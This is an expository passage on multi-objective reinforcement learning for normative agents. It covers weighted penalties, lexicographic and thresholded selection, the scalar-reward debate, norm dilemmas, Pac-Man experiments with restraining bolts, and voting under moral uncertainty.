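The test measures only the group's total ethical return, so it can hide what happens to individuals. In the game with four good gatherers and one poor one, the poor gatherer's individual return averaged −7.9 under the target policy and −18.1 under the policies the agents learned with the weight of 1.72. It nearly always survived, but the others had learned to gather faster and left it fewer apples.

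Both approximate methods also search for only one weight. With two ranked norms, the right value for one weight can depend on the other. In the four-policy example, $r_1$ had to exceed $r_2$, so a designer who raised the lower weight to stop one kind of violation might have to raise the higher one too. Repeated halving can't find two weights that depend on each other. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues leave groups of agents with several values to future work.

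## What can a weighted sum of objectives not express?

The methods for calculating weights work when a designer has ranked the norms in strict order. If the designer instead wants to allow a few violations but no more, there may be no weight that produces that behaviour.

Suppose a courier robot can cut through a private garden to save time, and from there through a second garden. Each garden it crosses counts as one violation, with penalty $w$, and there is no discounting.

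| Policy | Violations | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep to the road | 0 | 0 | $0$ |
| B: cross the first garden only | 1 | 4 | $4 - w$ |
| C: cross both gardens | 2 | 10 | $10 - 2w$ |

Suppose an agent can choose among three trips: A earns 0 with no violations, B earns 4 with one, and C earns 10 with two. The designer wants the agent to earn as much as possible with at most one violation per trip, so it should choose B. If a weighted sum subtracts $w$ for each violation, A scores 0, B scores $4 - w$ and C scores $10 - 2w$. B beats A only if $w$ is below 4 and beats C only if $w$ is above 6, so no weight makes B the best choice. With a weight of 5, for example, A and C both score 0 and B scores −1.

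If we plot task reward against violations, the straight line from A to C passes through 5 points at one violation, and B lies below that line at 4. A weighted sum can select only policies on the outer edge of the plot, the convex hull, so it cannot select B, even though neither A nor C is better than B on both counts. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, draw the same situation for a car that trades speed against comfort, with one reasonable compromise that no weights select.

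Whether this problem arises depends on the numbers. If the first garden were worth 6 points and C still earned 10, any weight between 4 and 6 would make B the best. A designer who doesn't know the environment can't tell in advance whether a weight exists for a given budget.

### Judging averages or episodes

Suppose the courier tosses a coin before each trip to choose between A and C. On average it earns 5 points and commits one violation, which is better than B's 4 points and one violation. But on half its trips it crosses two gardens and breaks the designer's rule.

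To compare the coin-tosser with B, the designer has to decide whether the rule applies to averages or to single trips. Let $\vec{G}$ be the list of an episode's totals, here its task reward and its violations, and let $u$ be a utility function, which turns such a list into one number. The averaged criterion takes the average first and then applies $u$:

$$V_{\text{averaged}} = u\left(\mathbb{E}[\vec{G}]\right)$$

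The per-episode criterion applies $u$ to each episode and then takes the average:

$$V_{\text{per-episode}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u(\vec{G})\right]$$

Let $u$ be the task reward, minus 100 if the trip has more than one violation. Under the averaged criterion (called "scalarised expected returns" in the literature), the coin-tosser scores 5 and B scores 4. Under the per-episode criterion ("expected scalarised returns"), the coin-tosser scores 0 on half its trips and −90 on the other half, an average of −45, while B still scores 4.

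With a weighted sum the two criteria always agree, because averages add up:

$$\vec{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}[\vec{G}] = \mathbb{E}[\vec{w} \cdot \vec{G}]$$

With a penalty of 3 per violation, for example, the coin-tosser's average totals give $5 - 3 = 2$. Its individual trips score 0 and 4, which also average 2. A fixed penalty per violation therefore does not let the designer prefer violations spread evenly across episodes to the same number concentrated in a few.

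Whether to judge an agent by its average over many episodes or by each episode depends on who bears the harm. In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) use commuting as an example where the average is the right criterion, since a route that is usually fast is worth an occasional delay. A medical treatment should be judged per episode, because each patient cares about their own outcome. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery company with two large clients. If it serves one client per episode, chosen at random, it treats them equally on average, but in every episode one client receives nothing. Most norms resemble the medical case, since the owner of a trampled garden gains nothing when the courier avoids other gardens. An emissions limit is closer to the commuting case, because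 the total is what matters.

Under either criterion, $u$ has to apply to totals. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn against applying it to the reward of each step. The courier never enters two gardens in one step, so a budget of one violation per step would allow any number of violations in total.

### Penalising only the violations over budget

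A designer can often recover the per-episode rule by changing what counts as a violation. Suppose the courier loses $p$ points for the second garden and nothing for the first. Then A scores 0, B scores 4 and C scores $10 - p$. For any $p$ above 6, B is best and the coin-tosser averages less than 2. The total is still the task reward minus a penalty, but the penalty now applies only to violations beyond the first.

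In this example, the courier can tell from its position how many violations it has already committed. In a town full of gardens, however, it would need a counter, which a restraining bolt's automaton can provide.

Singh and colleagues use a more general version of this method. Their agent observes its running totals $\vec{R}_t$, and its reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = u(\vec{R}_t) - u(\vec{R}_{t-1})$$

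As with potential-based rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, and the sum is the utility of the final totals, provided that $u$ is 0 at the start and there is no discounting. An ordinary learning algorithm can then optimise the per-episode criterion. For a budget of $k$ violations, they use a smooth utility:

$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - v$$

Here $R$ is the task return, $v$ is the number of violations, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and acts as a gate. The gate is almost fully open within the budget, so the agent keeps its return, and almost shut beyond it. With $k = 1$, A scores 0, B scores 2.99 and C scores −1.98.

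### Comparing objectives in order

An agent with a separate Q-table for each objective can compare actions on one objective at a time instead of summing the objectives. Lexicographic selection does this by ranking the objectives strictly and applying that ranking to single actions instead of whole policies. In every state, the agent keeps only the actions that are best on the top objective, then compares those on the next one.

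Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), gives the example of an automated taxi whose customer is waiting nearby. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and the taxi may not stop on the road because a parking spot is close by.

| Action | Q-value for the norms | Q-value for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | −1 | 100 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 0 | 40 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 0 | 60 |
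| Drive at 70 km/h | −1 | 80 |

The taxi rules out both stopping and driving at 70, then picks 50 over 30 because it earns more. A weighted sum would lead to the same choice only with a penalty above 40. With lexicographic selection, the designer doesn't need to know that figure, and the choice stays the same if the fare doubles.

The method is strict, though, because any improvement on the top objective, however small, outweighs everything below it. For example, the courier will make no deliveries if each one carries a one-in-a-million risk of a violation and staying at home carries none.

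Strictness also makes the method sensitive to errors in the Q-values. Two equally lawful actions might have estimates of 0.999 and 0.998 because training has not finished, and the agent would then choose the first regardless of how well each action serves the task. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by treating values within a small tolerance as equal. It proves that the agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the tolerance stays above zero but below the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. Such a tolerance lets the agent ignore small errors without allowing trade-offs between objectives, but a designer rarely knows the smallest gap before training.

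### Adding a tolerance

Alcaraz uses a larger tolerance deliberately, so that an agent can accept a small risk of a violation for a large gain. The thesis calls this δ-lexicographic selection. For each objective $i$ except the last, the agent keeps every action $x$ that satisfies

$$Q_i(s,x) \ \ge\ \max_{x'} Q_i(s,x') - \delta$$

where $x'$ ranges over the actions that are still in play. On the last objective it takes the best. Suppose three actions have these (norm, task) values: $a$ is (0, 10), $b$ is (−1, 20) and $c$ is (−0.2, 15). Strict selection picks $a$. With $\delta = 0.3$ the agent keeps $a$ and $c$ and picks $c$.

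Alcaraz also suggests setting the tolerance as a percentage of the distance between the best and worst values. A tolerance of 10% would be 0.1 here, and the agent would choose $a$ again. But the choice then depends on actions that nobody would take. If the taxi also had a much worse action available, with a norm value of −10, the tolerance would rise to 1 and the agent would choose $b$.

Alcaraz tested strict and relaxed selection on a simulated taxi in a 10-by-10 grid. The taxi had to collect a passenger and reach a building without driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping on the road, although speeding and stopping were allowed in some circumstances. After two million training steps on the first version of the task, the taxi avoided violations and earned 77 of the 79 points available to a lawful taxi. It lost the other 2 because its state did not show when the morning was about to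 end. In a version with different rewards, it reached the lawful maximum of 140.5.

The two kinds of selection led to different behaviour only on the last map, which had a shortcut across one square of pavement. The strict agent kept to the road, while an agent with a tolerance of 1 took the shortcut and earned more, with one violation. This shows that the tolerance can have its intended effect, but the map had only one such square, so it doesn't test whether the agent would stop at one violation.

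That is doubtful, because the tolerance applies afresh to every choice. Once a courier with a tolerance of 1 is in the first garden, entering the second adds one more violation, which is within the tolerance, and earns 6 more points, so it goes on. The courier therefore follows either A or C, never B, depending on how it learned its Q-values. If they were learned on the assumption that it behaves lawfully from the next step onward, entering the first garden appears to lead to one violation, so the courier enters and ends up following C. If they reflect what it will really do next, entering leads to two violations, so it stays on the road and follows A.

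### Thresholds and why they are hard to learn

In thresholded lexicographic selection, the designer states how good is good enough. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define it by cutting off each value $v_i$ at a threshold $\tau_i$ before comparing:

$$\min(v_i, \tau_i)$$

The last objective has no threshold. With a threshold of −1 for the norm, A and B both count as −1 and C counts as −2. A and B tie on the norm, so B ranks first because its task reward is higher than A's.

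A threshold is absolute, whereas a tolerance is relative to the best available action. Tercan and Prabhu compare "I need to get there in 30 minutes" with "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". For the merchant, a threshold of −1 allows only the one dangerous square it has to cross, while a tolerance of 1 would allow a second. If the designer sets the threshold at 0, no journey to market can meet it, so the merchant minimises violations.

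The rule gives exactly what the courier's designer wanted when applied to complete policies, but learning to follow it one action at a time is difficult. Q-learning relies on the assumption that the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, which is false when there is a budget. Adding the running totals to the state restores only some of the information about the agent's earlier path.

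Tercan and Prabhu show that the usual method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, can fail even in a predictable maze. The agent's first objective is to reach a goal, which gives $R$ points on arrival, and its second is to avoid bad squares on the way. Suppose the designer sets the threshold at $R$. With discounting, every action before the final step is worth less than $R$, so the agent pursues only the first objective and ignores the bad squares. Without discounting, every action that leaves the goal reachable is worth $R$, so the agent has no reason to go there.

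They propose changing the policy directly, in directions that improve one objective without worsening higher-priority ones. On a maze of this type, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes, and 7 of 10 did when avoiding bad squares came first. This improves on the older method, which could not solve the problem, but the success rate is low for a small maze. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which applied a thresholded method to simulated driving, warns that the method suits only problems that tolerate small local imperfections.

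Chance causes a further problem under the averaged criterion. Suppose a delivery has two legs, each with a slow road and a fast one. Each fast road carries a 10% risk of a violation that ends the trip. Taking it saves 6 minutes on the first leg and 2 on the second. The designer wants at least 88% of trips to arrive lawfully and, subject to that, wants them to be as fast as possible.

| First leg | Second leg | Lawful arrivals | Minutes saved |
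|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 100% | 0 |
| Slow | Fast | 90% | 2 |
| Fast | Slow | 90% | 6 |
| Fast | Fast | 81% | 8 |

The best plan is to take the fast road on the first leg and the slow road on the second. But once an agent has reached the second leg, the fast road gives it a 90% chance of arriving lawfully, which is enough, so it learns to take the fast road there. It then has to take the slow road on the first leg, because taking the fast road on both gives only an 81% chance. This saves 2 minutes, when the best plan would have saved 6 with the same chance of arriving lawfully. Trips that ended on the first leg never reach the second, so the agent's situation there doesn't reflect the part of the allowance they used up.

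*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) first reported this problem, showing that value-based multiobjective methods can settle on a policy that another policy matches or beats on every objective. Ding and colleagues explain that to avoid this, the agent would need to know what happens on all the other paths its policy might take and how likely each one is. They describe a later algorithm that usually finds the best policy by recording the whole path, but its table grows exponentially with the number of states.

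Ding and colleagues also show that a small error can cause a large loss when there is a threshold. In their example, one action is worth (10, 5) and another (8.5, 6). The agent wants the highest second number, but it loses 100 points if the first falls short of a threshold that lies between 8.5 and 9. If the agent overestimates the second action's first number by 0.5, it chooses that action expecting a utility of 6 and gets −94, when the other action would have given it 5. With a single reward, overrating an action by 0.5 loses the agent at most 0.5. So a weighted sum can express fewer rules, but it is less sensitive to small errors, which estimates nearly always contain.

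### The dispute over scalar reward

These limits are part of a wider argument about whether one number can represent everything an agent should care about. In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of a scalar reward, meaning a single number. They pointed out that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and preferred a general method to methods designed specifically for multiple objectives.

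Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted combinations miss some compromises, as with policy B, and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering. They answered the argument about generality by pointing out that a scalar is a list with one entry, which makes methods for lists more general. They added that animals have separate drives, such as hunger and pain, which work on different time scales. They agreed that a scalar reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation, but said that even if it could produce general intelligence, they would advise against it because of the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour. Vamplew and others had argued in 2018 that aligning an agent with human wishes is a problem with several objectives.

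A Markov reward depends only on the agent's latest step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no such reward can express certain tasks, and it gives efficient algorithms for identifying those tasks. For example, a convention might allow a robot to keep left in two corridors or keep right in both, but not to switch sides between them. A Markov reward that makes both permitted policies optimal has to make left and right equally good in each corridor, which makes switching optimal too. The robot needs to remember which side it chose first.

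Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state exactly when a Markov reward is enough. The designer's preferences between possible histories, including gambles over them, must satisfy five conditions:

- **Completeness:** the designer can compare any two options, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** preferences do not run in circles.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.
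- **Continuity:** if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them but does not reverse it.

If and only if all five hold, there is a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$, which may vary from step to step, such that the value $u$ of a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$ is

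$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

and the designer prefers whatever has the higher average value. They have also written the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

A strict ranking breaks continuity. The designer prefers a lawful trip that earns 10 to a lawful trip that earns 5, and prefers both to a violation. The designer then prefers the second trip to a gamble between the first trip and a violation, unless the probability of a violation is zero, in which case the gamble is better. Continuity requires some probability at which the designer is indifferent between the gamble and the second trip, and no such probability exists.

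A limit on the average number of violations breaks independence. If the limit is one, the designer prefers B, which has one violation, to C, which has two. But if each is mixed half and half with A, the mixture with C averages one violation and 5 points, and the mixture with B averages half a violation and 2 points. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the designer prefers the one with C because it scores higher. Bowling and colleagues show that such constraints can also break continuity.

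A per-episode budget with a finite penalty for exceeding it satisfies the first four conditions but not the last. The designer prefers that the courier cross a garden and earn more if it hasn't yet entered one, but after one crossing prefers that it stay out and earn less. Adding a count of violations to the state solves this, so the per-episode budget is the easiest of these rules to turn into a single reward.

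A list of rewards can express a strict ranking of objectives. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that preferences which satisfy all the axioms of expected utility except continuity correspond to lists of utilities compared in order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to agents that act over many steps. It proves that with such ordered rewards, a finite environment with discounting always has a policy that is best from every starting state and needs neither memory nor randomness. Constrained problems lack this guarantee, and their best policy may have to act at random. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives which allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

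None of this settles which conditions a designer should accept. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that if every goal can be expressed as a reward, then no values can be incomparable, though some philosophers think justice and mercy are. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that researchers have historically used scalar rewards in large part because they are computationally convenient and fit the standard algorithms well. The failures of thresholded Q-learning suggest that this convenience matters a good deal.

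### Why a strict ranking can still have sufficient weights

As the previous section reported, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that suitable weights for a strict ranking of objectives always exist in a finite environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no single reward can express a strict ranking, except in trivial cases such as objectives that all agree. Both results can hold because they set different standards. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require only that the best policy under the weights also be the best under the ranking, whereas Skalse and Abate require the reward to put all policies in the right order.

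The courier example shows the difference. If avoiding violations always comes first, the right order is A, B, C. Any weight above 5 makes A the best policy, but only a weight above 6 puts all three in order. With a weight of 5.5, A scores 0, B scores −1.5 and C scores −1, so C comes ahead of B. With a weight of 7, they score 0, −3 and −4.

When random policies are allowed, no single weight can reproduce the strict ranking of all policies. If the courier follows C with a probability of 51% and A otherwise, it averages 1.02 violations and 5.1 points. The strict ranking puts B ahead of this policy because B has only one violation, but B earns 1.1 points less, so the weight has to exceed $1.1 / 0.02 = 55$ to put B ahead. At a probability of 50.1%, the weight has to exceed 505, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches one half. A is still the best policy for every weight above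 5, even when random policies are allowed.

Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training may produce. With a weight of 5.5, a courier that fails to learn A gets a higher reward for crossing two gardens than for crossing one. This is a good reason to set weights well above the calculated minimum, although very large weights bring back slow learning and limited precision.

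Sufficient weights exist for a strict ranking because its best policy always lies on the convex hull. The best policy under a budget may lie off the hull, and for B no weight meets even the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that needs neither memory nor randomness can be made optimal by some reward. The penalty for the second garden does this for B. So Vamplew and colleagues are right that weighting the original objectives is not enough, but another scalar reward may still produce the behaviour the designer wants.

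To write such a reward, the designer has to know a good deal about the environment. A designer can state "violations first, then earnings" without that knowledge, but needs it to work out that the weight must exceed 5. Shakerinava and colleagues, whose theory describes preferences that hold in any environment, concede that a simpler scalar reward may be enough for a particular task when the environment is known and fixed.

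## What happens when norms conflict or cannot be kept for certain?

A dilemma is a situation in which an agent can keep one norm only by breaking another. Suppose a courier robot has to deliver a medicine by noon and stay out of private gardens, but the road is too slow and the only shortcut runs through a garden. If keeping a norm scores 0 and breaking it scores −1, the road scores (−1, 0) on the deadline and the gardens, and the shortcut scores (0, −1). Neither route scores 0 on both, so no policy is best on every norm, however long the robot trains, and somebody has to decide which norm the robot should break.

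When two norms conflict, the one that gives way still matters. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) uses a standard example from moral philosophy in which you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and see a drowning child on the way. You ought to save the child, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, and it explains why you owe your friend an apology. Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that a single reward can represent this, because reasons come in different kinds and a reward is one number. Separate objectives address part of the objection, because the agent's Q-values still show −1 for the promise after it chooses to save the child. However, the agent won't apologise unless the designer adds a contrary-to-duty obligation to do so.

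### Strict ranking and the car in the garage

The simplest way to settle dilemmas is to rank the norms strictly. There is then always a best policy, and the designer never has to decide how many minor violations equal one serious violation. A strict ranking also prevents many small gains from together justifying a grave wrong. Shakerinava and colleagues compare such rankings to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which put the duty not to harm humans above everything else.

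A strict ranking of norms causes trouble when the agent can't be certain of keeping the top one. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) give the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Any drive carries some risk of a collision, so the best policy under a strict ranking is to stay in the garage, where there is none, like the courier that makes no deliveries. With a fixed penalty, the car could still drive. If a trip is worth 10 points and one trip in a million ends in a collision, a penalty of a million points reduces the average value of a trip by only 1 point.

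The car also neglects every norm below the top one. It stays in the garage even if it has a lower-ranked duty to get a patient to hospital. The merchant that circled near its home to avoid dangerous squares behaved similarly.

A small slack on each higher objective would let the car out. The planning algorithm in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) retains every action within a set distance of the best one before considering the next objective, much like δ-lexicographic selection. As with that method, small risks can add up over a journey.

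### Loosening the ranking in *Pac-Man*

Neufeld and colleagues loosened the ranking differently, by making each rank count a fixed number of times as much as the one below it. They tested this in a version of *Pac-Man*, which has far too many states to calculate the weights exactly.

The agent moves through a maze of 5 by 18 squares and earns 10 points for each of 55 food pellets, plus 500 for eating them all. It loses 1 point per step and 500 if it runs into one of two ghosts that wander at random. After eating one of two power pellets, it can briefly eat ghosts for 200 points each. A perfect game is worth 1,795 points, including 800 for eating ghosts.

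They wrote six normative systems for this game:

| Normative system | Norms |
|---|---|
| Vegan | Eat no ghost |
| Vegetarian | Eat no ghost, but the blue one is permitted |
| Hungry | Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 |
| HungryVegan | Hungry and Vegan together, with Hungry ranked higher |
| HungryVegetarian | Hungry and Vegetarian together, with Hungry ranked higher |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | HungryVegan, plus a duty to stop for one turn after eating a ghost |

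HungryVegan is a dilemma. HungryVegetarian isn't, because eating the blue ghost early satisfies both norms. The duty to stop is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

A normative restraining bolt tracked violations and subtracted the penalties, as in the merchant's world, but neural networks replaced the Q-table. The networks took as input 83 features of the game, such as the position of the nearest food, and the current state of each norm's automaton. The agents learned with two standard algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q-values, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and limits the size of each adjustment. Both used one combined reward because the standard software for deep reinforcement learning doesn't support separate objectives.

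To compare trained agents, they used this rating:

$$\zeta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{G}{r_{\max}}\right] + \sum_i b^{w(i)}\;\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{v_i}{v_i^{\max}}\right]$$

$G$ is the game score and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible score. For norm $i$, $v_i$ is the number of violations in a game, $v_i^{\max}$ the maximum possible, and $w(i)$ the norm's rank, with 1 the lowest. Two norms may share a rank. Perfect play adds 1 to the rating, perfect compliance with a norm of rank 1 adds $b$, and perfect compliance with a norm of rank 2 adds $b^2$. If $b$ is large enough, the policy with the highest rating is also the best policy under a strict ranking. In this rating, $b$ is 10.

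To apply this formula to the car, suppose a completed trip counts as 1 and staying at home as 0, and let $p$ be the chance of a collision. Staying in the garage gets a rating of $b$ and driving gets $1 + b(1-p)$, so driving is better whenever $p$ is below $1/b$. With $b = 10$, the car leaves the garage, but it would do so even at a 9% chance of a collision. To limit the risk to one in a million, the designer must set $b$ to a million. The formula therefore solves the garage problem only if the designer can say how much risk is acceptable.

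### Searching for the penalties

The agents learned from game points and penalties and never received this rating as a reward. A search program used the rating afterwards to judge the penalties. For each normative system, the program ran 100 trials. In each trial it chose penalties between 50 and 5,000, trained five agents with them and rated each agent over 1,000 games. It used the results so far to decide which penalties to try next.

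In theory, a designer could calculate the penalties from the rating formula, because the rating is a weighted sum. An agent can eat at most four ghosts, so for Vegan the matching penalty is $10 \times 1{,}795 / 4$, or about 4,490 points per ghost. The search found a penalty of 1,637. Both may be sufficient, since violations and game score fell as the penalty rose and then levelled off. For the Hungry norm in HungryVegan, the same calculation gives 179,500 points, about 36 times the largest penalty in the search, which could make learning very slow. The search avoids this problem by looking for penalties that work with the actual learning algorithm.

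Searching for suitable penalties by trial takes a lot of computing. Training one agent for 20 million steps, which several of the systems needed, took about 5 hours on one processor core, so 100 trials with five agents each would take about 2,500 core-hours. More trials also won't reliably find a policy that isn't the best one under any fixed penalties, such as crossing one garden but never two.

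### What the agents learned

Neufeld and colleagues then trained 20 new agents with the chosen penalties and tested each for 10,000 games. They did this with both algorithms, although each search had used only one.

| Normative system | Algorithm | Games breaking Hungry | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 64.7% | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
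| None | PPO | 72.7% | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 12.1% | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 5.6% | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| HungryVegan | DQN | 40.6% | 0.093 | 18% | 44 |
| HungryVegan | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| HungryVegetarian | DQN | 17.3% | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
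| HungryVegetarian | PPO | 4.8% | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | DQN | 11.9% | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

(In the rows without norms, the count of ghosts includes both colours.)

The vegan agents scored over 600 points less per game than the agents without norms, largely because their norm ruled out the 800 points for ghosts. They earned 84% to 87% of the roughly 995 points still available, while the agents without norms earned 83% of their own maximum and won fewer games.

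Under Vegetarian, PPO ate the blue ghost 0.73 times per game, compared with 1.90 for DQN. This gap accounts for most of the difference in score. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart. An agent that doesn't use a permission breaks no norm, so its record of violations looks good even though it is needlessly cautious.

In HungryVegan, the right behaviour is to eat exactly one ghost, and to eat it early. PPO came close, breaking the higher norm in about 4% of games and eating more than one ghost in 5.6%.

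DQN broke the higher norm, Hungry, in 41% of games and won only 18%. It ate a ghost in roughly 9% of games, so in about half of all games it ate no ghost and didn't break Hungry either. That is possible only if its score in those games never reached 100. An agent that loses early, or hides and scores nothing, keeps both norms. DQN may have learned to do this or may just have played badly. It also used penalties that the search had chosen for PPO.

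With the added duty to stop after eating a ghost, DQN did much better, breaking the Hungry norm in 12% of games. It isn't obvious why an extra norm should help, but this system's penalties came from a separate search. Both algorithms almost always obeyed the duty to stop.

### How much depends on $b$

The value of $b$ sets how much extra harm to a higher norm the designer will accept for a gain on a lower one. Suppose one agent under HungryVegetarian breaks the Hungry norm in 5% of games and eats an average of 0.4 orange ghosts per game, out of a possible two, while another breaks the norm in 7% of games and eats 0.1. Leaving the game score aside, the first agent gains $0.02b^2$ on the higher norm and loses $0.15b$ on the lower one, so it rates better only if $b$ is above 7.5.

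Neufeld and colleagues could recompute the ratings of their HungryVegetarian trials for any $b$ without retraining. The best-rated penalties changed at $b$ values of about 6.9, 11.5 and 61. Raising $b$ improved compliance with the Hungry norm only slightly, while the agents ate many more orange ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues conclude that a lower $b$ can give better behaviour overall, though a designer who cares about the top norm above all else may disagree.

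Chance seems to have mattered as well. The researchers also tested an alternative pair of penalties for this system. With DQN, it cut violations of the Hungry norm from 17.3% to 7.8% of games and orange ghosts from 0.21 to 0.05 per game. With $b = 10$, the alternative pair rates about 103 and the original about 92, even though the search had picked the original for DQN. Five agents per trial may be too few to tell whether a pair of penalties is good or just got lucky results.

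### Learning from images

They also trained DQN agents on greyscale pictures of the game, shrunk to a third of their original height and width. Under Vegan, these agents ate only 0.0009 ghosts per game. Under Vegetarian, they ate 0.10 orange ghosts per game, about twice as many as the agents trained on features. The two colours are hard to tell apart because ghosts turn very pale when Pac-Man can eat them, and the greyscale probably made this harder. Under Hungry, the agents broke the norm in 14% of games and won 65%, although the best did about as well as agents trained on features.

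The three systems that combine norms didn't produce usable agents. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay before the Hungry penalty. The agent receives that penalty when the score reaches 100, which may be long after it passed up a ghost, whereas the penalty for eating a ghost is immediate. The agent therefore learns to avoid ghosts much more easily than it learns to eat one in time. They suggest using potential-based rewards to fix this, but these would have to be adapted to norms.

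Even the agents that learned from images received the automaton states directly from the game. If a program had to recognise violations from the images, its mistakes would lead to undeserved penalties and missed violations.

### Penalties compared with planning

Two other methods have used planning to keep *Pac-Man* agents to the Vegan and Vegetarian norms. Both use answer set programming, in which a solver looks for solutions that satisfy a list of logical rules. In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter (2025) leave the trained policy in place and compute an emergency plan when the policy would break a norm. The plan avoids violations over the next steps or makes them as minor as possible. In *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025) build such corrections into the training of a deep network.

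| Method | Vegan: violations | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: violations | Vegetarian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties with PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| Penalties with DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Emergency plans | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

The agents with penalties had fewer violations and higher scores under Vegan. Under Vegetarian the result is mixed, because OFTEN-DEEPRL had fewer violations than DQN and a higher score than PPO. The agents with penalties also trained on more games, although each training step took less time. The planning methods need an abstract model of the game and handle only maintenance obligations, which rules out the duty to eat a ghost early.

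Neufeld and colleagues also tried their search on the merchant, whose weights they had earlier calculated exactly. The search found different weights, but the merchant learned the same policy. One would expect this, because the exact method looks for the smallest sufficient weights, while the search accepts any that lead to the right behaviour.

### Who decides the ranking?

The researchers chose to rank the Hungry norm above the Vegan norm. People disagree about how to rank real norms, often because they hold different ethical theories. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give each theory its own reward function and a credence, the probability that the theory is right. Credences add up to 1, and the designer might base them on personal judgement or a survey.

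The obvious next step is to weight each theory's rewards by its credence and add them up. The result then depends on the scale of each theory's numbers. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will hit $X$ people unless the agent pulls a switch, which sends it into one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory in this example counts only harm that the agent causes by acting:

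| Theory | Pull the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | $-X$ |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Deontology, multiplied by ten | −10 | 0 |

With equal credence in utilitarianism and deontology, the agent pulls the switch if $X$ is above 2. If the designer uses the last row for deontology, $X$ has to be above 11. Yet both versions of deontology represent the same preferences, and neither utilitarianism nor deontology includes a rate for converting its units into the other's.

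Ecoffet and Lehman therefore propose treating theories as voters, so that a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on its scale. In Nash voting, every theory gets the same budget of votes, and a separate network for each theory learns how to cast them. The agent takes the action with the largest total after weighting by credence. With only one decision to make, each theory puts all its votes on the action it ranks highest, so the theory with more credence wins, whether the trolley threatens two people or ten. When they offered a compromise, Nash voting never chose it, and took only actions that one of the theories ranked highest.

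In variance voting, the designer subtracts each theory's average Q-value in a state and divides by how much its Q-values typically vary. The agent considered the number of people at risk and accepted compromises, but adding an option that nobody wants can change its decision. Suppose the agent makes one decision with equal credence in utilitarianism and deontology, and $X$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10. By the formula, it pulls the switch when $X$ is above about 6. Now add a "doomsday" button that scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. The button increases the spread of utilitarian Q-values far more than that of deontological ones, so the agent would pull the switch only if $X$ were above about 32. In experiments too, the button made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously pulled the switch.

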